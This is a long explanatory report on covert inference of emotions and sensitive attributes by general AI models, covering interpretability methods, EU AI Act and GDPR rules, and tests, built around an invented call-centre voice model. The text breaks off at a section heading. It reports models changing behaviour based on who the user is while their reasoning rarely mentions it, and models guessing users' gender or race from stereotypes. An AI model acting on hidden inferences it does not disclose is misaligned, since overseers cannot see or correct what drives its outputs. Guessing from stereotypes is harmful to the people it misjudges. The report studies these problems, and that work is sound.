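# Can developers show that a general AI model does not covertly infer emotions or sensitive attributes?

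## What it means for a model to infer something about a person

A general model is an AI model that its developer trains for many tasks instead of one, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. Many large language models now take voice and images as well as text. While a general model answers a question or summarises a document, it also estimates things about the people involved, such as their gender, their nationality, how much they know and what mood they are in. It can make these estimates without being asked, and its answer often gives no sign of them. A covert inference is an estimate that nobody requested and the model does not state.

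Many covert inferences are harmless or useful, as when a chatbot infers that a user is a beginner and simplifies its explanation. Others concern sensitive attributes, meaning traits that the law protects or restricts, such as race, religion, political opinion, health or sexual orientation. The European Union's AI Act also prohibits some inference of emotions at work and in schools. So a developer may want to tell a customer or a regulator that its model does not make a particular inference. Whether the developer can support that claim depends on what "infer" means for a model, and the word has several meanings.

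### From input to activations to output

A language model works on numbers, so software first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies three fairly small open models in which that list has 4,096 entries. A voice model does something similar with short slices of sound.

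The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things to them. Its attention step brings information from earlier positions into later ones: in "Maria lost her keys", the list for "her" can pick up something from "Maria". The layer computes a weight for each position it can draw on and adds in a blend of their contents according to those weights. A second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and computes new features from whatever is now there. Both steps add their results to the running list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internals, write the whole layer as

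$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the lists after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the lists halfway through that layer, after attention and before the MLP. The numbers at any depth are therefore the starting numbers plus everything the earlier steps have added.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing an input. The model turns the last layer's activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

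If these lists contain information such as the user's nationality, it is usually a pattern across many entries. No entry is labelled, so someone has to search for the pattern, which requires access to the activations. Developers have that access, but customers using a chat window do not.

### A guess that shows only in the answer

Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower to a chatbot and later asks, "What is the exchange rate with the U.S. dollar?" The chatbot gives the rate against the euro. The user never said which currency to compare with the dollar, so the model assumed one, without mentioning France. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and gives two reasons for calling the behaviour an inference. It is consistent, since the same model answers "what is the capital" with "Paris". It also depends on the cue, since a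 mention of Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing would have produced answers that fit Japan.

It is less clear what the model inferred. An American planning a week in Paris would also want the euro rate, so the answer is consistent with both "this user is French" and "this conversation is about France". A better question would distinguish between these two explanations. Choi and colleagues use "Where can I renew my driver's license?", which few tourists need to know. A model's revealed belief is what it assumes about a person, judged from its answers to questions that depend on the attribute. The internal counterpart is the user model, the representation of the user's attributes in the model's activations.

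### Encoded, used, expressed

A model encodes an attribute when someone can read the attribute from its activations. It uses the attribute when the attribute changes what the model does. It expresses the attribute when it outputs a statement of the attribute. In the exchange about the dollar, the model used a guess about the user, or about the user's location, without expressing it.

In practice, information can be present at one of these levels and absent from another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that is merely represented from information that later computation uses. The paper takes this warning from neuroscience, where researchers can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from broad stretches of the visual system, yet only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.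 *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models, on a task with about fifty candidate answers. The researchers took the trials where the model had picked a wrong answer and trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from activations, to find the right one. In one condition the probe found the correct answer in the last layer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance, even though the model had printed a different one.

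A model can also use an attribute without expressing it. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models the identities of 280 users and compared the results on tasks where identity should not matter. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said was 5 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. The reasoning text mentioned who the user was in only 118 of 14,066 trials. The researchers had only summaries of these models' reasoning, so the true figure may be higher, but it would have to be much higher to account for the shifts.

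The most obvious remedy is to train a model never to remark on a user's mood. This will stop the remarks, but Holmov and colleagues point out that it need not remove the influence of the inferred mood on the model's responses, and may make the model's representation of the user harder to inspect.

### Why prediction rewards a picture of the writer

Language models learn to model users without developers designing them to. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model is trained only to predict how a document continues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model cannot do this well for a forum thread without modelling the participants, including their aims, personalities and writing styles. A frustrated customer words a reply differently from a satisfied one, as Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) note in *Emotion Concepts and their Function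 in a Large Language Model*, so a model that registers the frustration will predict the reply better.

The argument has a mathematical form. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model whose every training text comes from a freshly invented artificial language that the model never sees described. The best possible predictor weights each candidate language by how well it explains the text so far, and then averages their predictions. With kinds of writer, $w$, in place of languages, the rule reads

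$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_w p(w \mid \text{text})\, p(\text{next} \mid w, \text{text})$$

An invented example shows how accounting for a writer's state can improve prediction. Suppose a fifth of customers who write in are frustrated, and the next word is "unacceptable" 1% of the time for frustrated customers and 0.01% of the time for satisfied ones. A model that ignores the writer's state gives the word a probability of about 0.2%. If the message opens with "I have now asked three times", and a second model raises the chance of frustration to 90%, it gives the word about 0.9%. When the word does come next, the second model has given it over four times the probability, and training pushes towards the internal numbers that produced that increase.

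*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a small example of this. Andreas generated 10,000 short encyclopedia articles by three types of author: one believed a set of propositions A, one believed a different set B, and one believed everything in both. The articles were not labeled by author type. He trained a small language model on the text, and a linear classifier could then identify the author type from the model's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. The model could also use this information when generating text. When Andreas set its initial state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

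That is a toy example with three clearly defined authors, but he also describes an older experiment on real text. Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was positive or negative, and it predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Setting that unit to a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the model wrote.

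After pre-training, developers adjust the model so that human raters prefer its answers. Choi and colleagues see this as a second source of user models, because an answer that suits the person asking tends to score better.

None of this proves that a given model encodes a given attribute. Training pushes a model to encode an attribute only if the attribute leaves some trace in the input and helps to predict what comes next, and Andreas says that real models infer writers' states much less cleanly than his toy model did. Still, the fact that a developer never trained a model to detect emotion is only weak evidence that the model doesn't detect it.

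### Stored facts, evidence and stereotypes

A model can have a fact about a person without inferring it. The fact may be in the input, as when an application passes along the user's email address, or the model may have learned it in training. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a name and professional background and asked what it knew about the user, it recalled specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people they tried. A model can recall such facts only about people with a public record, but it can infer facts about anyone from what they type or say.

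To separate the two, the same study paired each well-known AI researcher with an invented person who had the same employer and an ordinary name. The invented people shifted Claude's behaviour in the same direction, but by less. Part of the effect evidently came from the employer, which affects Claude's behaviour even towards people it doesn't know, and the rest came from recognising the individual.

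Inferences differ in how much evidence supports them. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from a probe for the user's gender. For a neutral message, the probe gives a probability of 0.94 that the user is male. Adding "as a mum of three" lowers this only to 0.50, while "dad of three" raises it to 0.996. On the log-odds scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, the two phrases move the reading by the same amount, 2.75, in opposite directions. The model therefore gave both phrases equal weight, and the mother's message reached only 0.50 because the default was already strongly male. The three models that Holmov and colleagues studied also have a default user, who is a man, European, middle-income, apolitical and emotionally neutral, though the models hold most of these assumptions with modest confidence.

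A model can also infer an attribute by relying on a stereotype about a cue. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has a user say that they regularly lift heavy weights at the gym, then asks the model to fill in a Wikipedia-style infobox about that user, with fields such as gender and religion. Lifting weights is weak evidence of gender and even weaker evidence of religion. *DAIQ* (2025) tested models on questions that did not state the writer's gender and found that the models still assigned one. The rate was stable across repeated runs, which suggests a built-in assumption rather than random noise.

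An accurate guess and a stereotyped one can both matter legally, because either can change how a system treats someone. They also call for different tests. If a tester finds that a model's guesses are no more accurate than chance, the model may be making no inference, or it may be making a poor one about every person. Holmov and colleagues therefore study who the model assumes the user to be, whether or not the assumption is correct.

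### The call-centre case

The discussion from here on uses an invented case, in which a developer sells a general voice model to companies that run call centres. The model processes the audio of each call, writes a summary for the customer's file and sends the employee a short coaching note, such as "let the caller finish before you offer a refund". The developer never trained the model on emotion labels, and the product has no field for mood. The developer's documentation states that "the model does not infer staff emotions".

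That sentence can make any of three claims.

| Level | What the claim then says | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed | No summary or note describes an employee's mood | A note telling an employee that she sounded irritated |
| Used | An employee's mood makes no difference to any summary or note | Different coaching for the same words, because one speaker sounded angry |
| Encoded | Nobody can read an employee's mood from the activations | A probe that picks out the angry employees better than chance |

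The developer could check the claim about expression by reading a large sample of notes. The claim about use is harder to check, partly because angry people also tend to talk faster and louder. The advice to "slow down" in a note may be based on speed alone, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as using an inference about emotion.

The claim that a model does not encode mood is so strong that it would be false even of a tape recorder. A classifier could detect the anger in a recording of an angry voice, but nobody would say that the tape had inferred anything. The claim will also be false of any model whose activations preserve enough of the sound. Encoding is better evidence of inference if mood is easier to read from the deeper layers than from the input, because the model's processing has then made the mood more explicit.

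A call also involves two people. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and do not by themselves stay tied to one person. Signs of anger in the voice model's activations might therefore reflect the customer's anger, and the developer has made no promise about the customer.

To defend the claim, a developer has to start with the law, which determines which inferences count and who is responsible for them. The developer then tests what the model says and does. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. The developer therefore also examines the model's internals by training probes on its activations, having a second model describe the activations in words, and applying these methods to voice, images and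 text. If they find information about emotions or sensitive attributes, the developer tests whether the model uses it and tries to remove it. The developer must then work out how strong a claim of absence the results support and present the evidence to a regulator.

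## Which inferences the law prohibits and what a developer must answer for

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists the practices that the Act bans outright. Two of its original bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025, concern inferences about people. Article 5(1)(f) covers emotions at work and in education, and Article 5(1)(g) covers traits such as race and religion. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

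The Act's bans are short, and most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an entry on an Italian law site. The Commission's download page, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), lists no revised version. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

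### Emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) applies only if someone places on the market, puts into service or uses a system "to infer emotions of a natural person", the setting is a workplace or an education institution, and the Act's exception for medical and safety reasons does not apply.

Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, whether for money or for free, including through online access. The provider is the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In the invented case, the ban applies to both the developer of the voice model, which is the provider, and each call-centre company, which is a deployer.

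The European Commission reads "emotions" broadly, so a provider can't escape the ban by having its product report an "angry attitude" instead of anger. It treats pain and fatigue as physical states, however, so under this ban a coaching note could describe an employee as tired but not as irritated.

A system may also detect a smile, a whisper or a raised voice, so long as it doesn't infer an emotion from it. The voice model would be reporting an emotion rather than a sound if it wrote "you lost your temper at 3:40" instead of "you raised your voice at 3:40". The advice to "slow down" is ambiguous, so its lawfulness may depend on whether the model inferred an emotion to produce it.

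"Workplace" covers physical and virtual spaces and extends to job applicants, trainees, volunteers and the self-employed. The Commission reads the medical and safety exception narrowly. Therapeutic use means medical devices with the EU's CE mark, and safety means protecting life and health, not property. A feature that monitored call-centre staff for signs of stress or burnout would be illegal even if the employer only wanted to help them.

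### The limit to biometric data

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data. The Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, but the ban does not use that term. The European Commission still reads the ban as limited to biometric data, so that it matches the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

Biometric data here means personal data produced by technically processing a person's bodily or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's examples include faces, gait, voice, heartbeat and typing rhythm. This definition is wider than the one in EU data protection law because the data need not be able to identify anyone. On this reading, the ban covers software that infers a worker's mood from how she types her emails, but not software that infers it from their wording.

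A sensible argument for the limit is that, without it, the Act would ban inferring mood from text at work but leave the same inference about customers outside its emotion rules. The argument against it is that the legislators had a term that would have imposed the limit but chose other words. So a developer who treats text as exempt is relying on a non-binding paragraph.

The voice model receives words and tone together. An employee's anger may be clear from her words, as when she says "I am furious" in a flat voice, or only from her tone, as when she says "certainly, sir" through gritted teeth. A product that gave the model only a transcript of each call would probably fall outside the ban because the transcript omits tone, although the Commission's own example is a written article, not transcribed speech. A developer whose model processes the audio directly has to find out whether the model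 infers emotion from the words or the tone.

### Race, religion and other listed traits

Article 5(1)(g) has five conditions. As with the ban on inferring emotions, someone must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must be a biometric categorisation system, meaning one whose purpose is to assign people to categories. It must categorise people individually instead of describing a crowd. It must use their biometric data to do so. Its aim must be to infer a trait on a closed list: a person's race, religion or philosophical convictions, politics, membership of a trade union, sexual orientation or sex life.

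The Act exempts some features that are a minor and technically necessary part of another service. The European Commission gives the example of a shopping site's filter that lets customers preview a product on their face. Developers may also label lawfully acquired biometric datasets, for instance to check that a training set represents every ethnic group.

The list omits health, ethnic origin, gender and age. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classifies systems that infer ethnic origin or health from biometric data as high-risk, which means the Act permits them under strict requirements. Age and gender do not count as sensitive for this purpose, so a shop could infer a customer's gender from her typing rhythm and show her different adverts without running a banned or high-risk categorisation system. Race and ethnic origin are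 hard to tell apart in voices, since an accent can suggest either. The 2025 guidelines treat a system that "claims to be capable" of deducing race from a voice as prohibited.

The ban on inferring race or religion applies everywhere, not only at work or in education, so the developer of the voice model is responsible for such inferences about both people on the call. Article 5 covers emotion inferences only about the employee.

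### Staff and customers on the same call

The European Commission gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, which breaks the ban. The call centre may still track its customers' anger under the ban, for example to help staff cope with difficult callers.

The European Commission's 2026 draft lists tracking customers' emotions as high-risk, even if a call centre only wants satisfaction statistics. The Commission's July 2026 guidelines on the AI Act's transparency rules confirm that every emotion recognition system is high-risk unless the Act bans it (European Commission, 2026). Deployers must tell people that such a system is operating, but telling them does not make its use lawful. The requirements for standalone high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality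 Unlocked*.

The coaching notes might be permitted, because the European Commission accepts emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results do not reach human resources staff and cannot affect her assessment, her promotion or the working relationship. This concession would no longer apply if a team leader could open the notes before an appraisal. Building a product that relies on it is also risky, because the Act itself makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, not for training.

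A system that monitors one person's emotions will also pick up other people's. The Commission discusses this problem for stadium cameras that look for aggression, which also film security staff, and for systems that analyse emergency calls. It accepts that such systems cannot wholly avoid inferring employees' emotions, and places them outside the ban because assessing employees is not their "primary objective". Deployers must still take precautions and make sure that no employee suffers as a result. A call centre that tracks only customers' emotions could make the same argument. The coaching product has a weaker case, since its notes are about the employees.

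### What a provider of a general system must do

The bans also cover general-purpose systems. The European Commission says a provider must not market a system that is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. It expects providers to take "effective and verifiable measures" against such behaviour and misuse where these are reasonably foreseeable and the measures are feasible and proportionate. The word "verifiable" suggests that a provider's assurance is not enough and that somebody else should be able to check whether the measures work.

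The Commission asks less of providers where a ban depends on a very specific purpose, and it includes the bans on emotion inference and biometric categorisation in this group. In its example, the provider of a general-purpose system that can recognise emotions may have no way of knowing whether a customer will use that function in a workplace, or whether a medical exception applies. The provider may therefore rely mainly on clear instructions and on terms of use that exclude the prohibited use. If it learns that a customer is misusing the system, it must act.

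This leniency helps a company that sells access to a model for any purpose, because the company doesn't know the setting in which the model will be used. It helps the developer in the invented case much less. That developer sells to call centres and designed the notes for coaching their staff, so it knows that the setting is a workplace. The demand for effective and verifiable measures therefore applies to it much more strongly.

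Terms of use do not protect the deployer either. An employer that uses a system to infer its workers' emotions breaks the law even if the contract forbade that use. Because the Commission expects compliance throughout a system's life, the developer has to update its evidence for each new version of the model.

### Capability, representation, purpose or use

None of this settles whether the emotion ban depends on what a system can do, what it represents internally, what it is for, or how someone uses it.

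The best evidence that a system's capability can bring it under the emotion ban is footnote 152 in the European Commission's list of the ban's conditions. The Commission attaches the footnote to "AI system to infer emotions" and, for placing a system on the market, adds the alternative that "the technology is capable of inferring emotions". This makes some sense, because nobody has yet used the system on the day of sale, and a seller could otherwise market a working emotion detector with a label forbidding its use. The article's wording also supports this reading slightly, since "for this specific purpose" qualifies only putting a system into service, not placing it on the market.

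But the Commission's other examples would make no sense if capability alone were enough to make a system prohibited. A system that detects anger in customers' voices can also detect it in employees' voices, yet the Commission treats the sale of such systems as lawful. It also accepts that providers may market general-purpose systems that can infer emotions, so long as they exclude the prohibited uses. Footnote 152 more plausibly means that a provider cannot defend itself by arguing that nobody has switched the function on yet. One line is weak support for a ban on every capable voice model, especially as the Commission says that the high fines justify interpreting the bans narrowly.

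The guidelines do not mention internal representations, but the European Commission's account of inferring could support the representation reading. In that account, a system infers when it deduces information through its own analytical processes, whether or not it tells anyone the result. The Commission's 2026 draft also classes a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood as emotion recognition, whether or not anyone else sees the result. If the intrusion consists in working out how a person feels, a model that does this intrudes even if it never reports the result.

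However, under the same draft, categorisation by sensitive traits requires biometric data as the input and the trait as "the output of the AI system". That passage is about high-risk systems, but Article 5(1)(g) relies on the same definition of biometric categorisation, so the requirement should apply there too. The draft has no matching sentence for emotions. Another objection to the representation reading is that it would cover almost any model that processes employees' voices.

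Purpose has the most support. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring emotions, and the European Commission considers that definition relevant to the ban. The Commission's treatment of stadium cameras also depends on their objective. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT, not the provider, sets its intended purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The argument would not help the call-centre developer anyway, because the developer chose the purpose itself. If its brochure promises "calmer agents in four weeks", a regulator could cite the brochure as evidence of that purpose.

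A test based on purpose alone would miss covert inferences, because nobody intends them. A developer could sell a model that reliably treats angry employees differently in its notes, truthfully say it never wanted this, and escape the ban. The Commission seems to have chosen the phrase "reasonably likely to behave" to cover such a product.

For deployers, the natural trigger for the prohibition is use. The Commission interprets "use" broadly, including misuse that nobody could have foreseen. This reading makes the employer who acts on a worker's mood responsible, because that is where the harm occurs. It leaves open whether an employer "uses" a system to infer emotions if it bought a summarising tool and does not know that the tool reacts to mood.

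No court has settled which of these readings is right, whether the limit to biometric data will stand, or how much a provider must know about its model's internals. Under the current texts, a model that only encodes employees' moods is unlikely to breach the ban. The risk of a breach becomes serious when an employee's mood changes the notes, even if neither the developer nor the call centre intended it.

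### The explicit rule for nudification systems

The legislators have since dealt more carefully with a similar problem in image generators. As with a voice model, the ability that makes an image generator useful also makes the prohibited result possible. In July 2026 they amended Article 5 to ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

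The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text of the new Article 5(1a). A provider breaks this ban if its system is intended to produce the prohibited material. A provider also breaks it if the system's design, training or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must also be able to correct misuse that people observe or report. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material.

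Recital 12, reprinted in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains that providers remain free to develop the underlying technical capability. Their safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. The recital suggests measures such as data cleaning, refusal training, output controls and content filters. Accidental generation by a deployer is not a breach. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that the maximum fine is again €35 million or 7% of turnover, though for small and medium-sized companies the maximum is the lower of the two.

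Article 5(1a) applies only to the nudification bans, and lawyers could draw opposite conclusions from that. A provider of a voice model could argue that the legislators made providers liable for what their systems can do in the case of nudification, but not emotion inference. A regulator could reply that the legislators also wrote a defence based on good safeguards for nudification, but gave none to providers of emotion-inferring systems. The 2025 guidelines already come close to the new standard, since they refer to likely behaviour and verifiable measures, so a developer who meets that standard would be in a good position under either argument.

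Even so, the standard works poorly for covert inference. A tester can ask an image generator for a forbidden picture, see whether it appears, and repeat the request to check whether the result is reproducible. Covert inference by the voice model may change a coaching note only slightly, or may have no visible effect.

### Inferred data under the GDPR

A system that Article 5 does not prohibit can still break other EU laws, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to uniquely identify someone. Emotions are not on the list, so an employee's irritation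 is ordinary personal data, and the employer needs only one of the GDPR's general legal grounds to process it. An inference that she is depressed, however, would concern her health and so fall under Article 9.

In case C-184/20, the Court of Justice considered in 2022 whether Article 9 covers facts that can only be inferred from the data. Lithuanian law required the heads of certain publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online. The published parts could include the name of a spouse or partner. That name is not itself a special category of data, but a reader can often deduce the sexual orientation of the person making the declaration from it. The Court held that publishing data from which someone could indirectly deduce a person's sexual orientation counts as processing special categories of data.

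The Court went further in a 2023 judgment on Meta, the owner of Facebook (case C-252/21). It held that Article 9 of the GDPR can apply whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. Under the purpose reading of the AI Act, a developer that never meant to infer religion may have a good defence to Article 5(1)(g), but the same defence is poor under the GDPR. The judgment also matters for models that guess from stereotypes, because a wrong guess about someone's religion can still fall under Article 9.

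If applied without limit, this reasoning would make almost every recorded call special-category data, since an accent can suggest ethnic origin and a cough can suggest illness. The Court has not gone that far, and it has not decided whether a temporary pattern in a model's activations, which no person reads, reveals anything in the legal sense. A developer could argue that the pattern lasts only a fraction of a second. A data protection authority could answer that the model computes it from an identifiable person's voice and that it may affect what the employer reads about her.

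The GDPR also complicates testing, because a developer needs speakers whose religion it knows to find out whether the voice model treats Muslim and Christian employees differently. The amended AI Act's new Article 4a, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives some help. It exceptionally allows providers and deployers to process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that synthetic or anonymous data would not be adequate and that they delete the data afterwards. This clearly suits a test for unequal treatment, but it is less clear that it covers a test of whether the model's activations encode religion when nobody suspects unequal treatment.

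The AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market, so the developer can train an emotion probe in its laboratory to test the model. But if the developer left that probe running on live calls to prove that the model was not inferring emotions, it would itself be operating a system that infers employees' emotions from their voices at work.

### Discrimination law and two American rules

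Under EU discrimination law, a court looks mostly at how an employer treated people, not at what a model represents. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, without sufficient justification. If a model encoded every employee's religion but this never affected its notes, the employees would have no claim under these rules.

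Equally, a developer could remove all trace of religion from the model's activations and still face legal difficulty if the notes were harsher to one group. Emotion is not a protected characteristic, but a model might mark down speech it classifies as agitated, and classify women's voices or some accents that way more often. That could be indirect sex or race discrimination even if the word "agitated" never appears.

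The rules on evidence are unusual in that once a worker establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The Court of Justice applied this idea as early as 1989 in *Danfoss*, a Danish case. It held that where a pay system was wholly opaque and women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to show that the system did not discriminate. A call centre that based appraisals on the model's notes, and could not explain why women received worse appraisals, could be in a similar position and would presumably ask the developer to explain.

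Outside the EU, few laws restrict inference itself. California lets residents, including employees, limit how businesses use their sensitive personal information, but this right does not cover information that a business handles without the purpose of inferring characteristics about them. It would therefore do little about an inference that a model makes unprompted. Colorado's privacy rules generally require consent for "sensitive data inferences" about consumers, but the term "consumer" excludes people acting as employees.

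### Claims the developer might have to support

The developer's documentation states that the model does not infer staff emotions. Taken literally, this promises more than the law probably requires, since it covers emotions inferred from words as well as tone, and estimates the model never shows as well as those it does. The developer could instead claim that the product is not for inferring staff emotions and that an employee's emotional tone does not affect its summaries or notes. This narrower claim would be easier to test and closer to what a regulator is likely to ask. The developer could also promise only that no call centre uses the product to infer staff emotions, but it doesn't control what its customers do.

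The table starts with the strongest claim about the model and ends with a claim about its use at work. The developer would need similar claims for the traits in Article 5(1)(g), and those claims would have to cover customers as well as staff.

| Claim about the voice model | Where it would matter | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot infer a speaker's emotions from the voice | The capability reading of Article 5(1)(f) | A prompt, or some further training, that gets the model to name emotions from tone |
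| Its activations do not encode an employee's emotions | The representation reading | A probe that picks out the angry employees better than chance |
| It forms no estimate of an employee's emotions from her tone, though it may from her words | The Commission's limit to biometric data | An estimate that changes when an actor repeats the same words in an angrier voice |
| An employee's emotional tone makes no difference to any summary or note | The Commission's test of how a system is "reasonably likely to behave" | Different advice for the same words and the same conduct, because one employee sounded angry |
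| No summary or note describes an employee's emotions | Any reading, as a bare minimum | One note telling an employee that she sounded irritated |
| Inferring staff emotions is not its purpose, and safeguards reliably prevent it | The purpose reading, and a safeguards standard like the one for nudification | A brochure that promises to spot angry staff, or a simple request that gets past the safeguards |
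| No call centre uses it to infer staff emotions at work | The ban on use, which binds the deployer | A manager who asks the model which employees sounded angry this week |

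## Testing what the model says and does

The developer can begin with black-box tests, which need only the model's inputs and outputs and can also be run by a customer or a regulator. A tester can ask the model outright about a person's emotions or sensitive attributes, look for attributions that the model had no grounds to make, or ask ordinary questions whose answers depend on the emotion or attribute. Each of these tests comes closer than the one before it to showing what the model assumes when nobody asks it to guess.

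### Asking outright

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran an early, large version of the direct test. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and labelled the writers by hand for eight attributes, including age, sex, income and location. Then they gave each writer's comments to nine language models and asked for three guesses per attribute. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income.

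The clues were often small. In one example, which the researchers invented to protect real users, someone complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 answers Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. After a commercial tool removed the place names it could detect, GPT-4 still identified the correct location about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

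The 85.5% measures agreement with the researchers' labels, since nobody asked the Reddit users. The researchers had advantages over the models, such as seeing which forum a comment came from, so their labels are probably good. But if a researcher and a model share a stereotype, the model's guess counts as correct even if it is wrong.

Later studies used newer models and other kinds of evidence. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki (2026) recruited 15 people in Japan who had paid for ChatGPT for over six months. Each asked GPT-5.2 to profile them on 18 items using their past conversations, and scored each inference from 1 to 6. They gave about 72% of the inferences a 5 or a 6. That figure is uncertain because the sample is very small and people readily accept agreeable descriptions of themselves.

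A low score is also hard to interpret. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Simón and Wilson gave GPT-4o 100 Reddit posts and asked for each writer's gender and age band. It got 76% of the genders right but only 41% of the age bands. A much smaller model they had trained for the task got 66% of the age bands right, on a different sample of posts. Some of its advantage may come from learning which ages are common on Reddit. Even so, GPT-4o's 41% probably understates how accurately a model could infer age from such posts with some training.

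In the call-centre case, the developer would play the voice model a recording and ask how the employee felt. Accurate answers would refute a claim that the model cannot infer emotion, but they would not show that it infers it while writing a coaching note. The question itself may prompt the inference, just as a person may first think about a stranger's age when asked to guess it.

### Attributions without evidence

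Instead of questioning the model, a tester can also read what it writes in normal use. If a summary describes a customer as "an elderly gentleman" when he gave only a policy number, the model has attributed an age and gender to him without being asked. The developer can search thousands of summaries and notes for such phrases. This directly tests the claim about what the model expresses, but it can't detect inferences that the model doesn't put into words.

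*DAIQ* comes at the problem from another side, by taking the evidence away. Its researchers started with 234 everyday questions on subjects such as finance, healthcare and travel, and dropped any that contained names, pronouns or cultural references. They put the remaining 212 to 18 models and asked for the writer's gender, race, income, education and whether they lived in a town or the country, with two options for each. For an attribute $A$, the response rate is

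$$RR_A = \frac{R_A}{Q}$$

where $Q$ is the number of questions and $R_A$ is the number for which the model picked one of the two values. *DAIQ* treats zero as the ideal, since the questions give no grounds for any answer.

Grok-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of GPT-4.1 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost never did. Some models guessed certain attributes much more often than others. Qwen2.5-72B rarely guessed race or gender but assigned an education level to the writers of over 95% of the questions. When models guessed, they mostly chose male, White, well-off, urban and highly educated. Guesses that the writer was female were concentrated in questions about caring and planning. One model, asked who might want to know what to do before a cruise, answered that the writer was a woman. Its stated reason was that women like to plan leisure travel in advance.

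However, the prompt pushed these models to guess. It told them to "decide on the best options" and did not offer "Unknown" as a choice. When the researchers added that option and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared. *DAIQ* therefore measures how readily a model guesses when the prompt pushes it to. A one-line change to the prompt can move the rate from near 100% to near zero, so a developer who reports such a rate should also report the prompt.

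The same study also tested whether a model's guess about gender affects its ordinary answers. The researchers had three models answer each question plainly, then again as if for a man and as if for a woman. The plain answer was usually a little closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For GPT-4.1, where it had guessed a man, the average distance was 0.93 to the male version and 0.96 to the female one. This suggests that the guess may affect the answer, but the topic could also explain the difference. A question about cloud servers may produce both a technical answer and a guess of "male" without either causing the other.

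### Revealed beliefs

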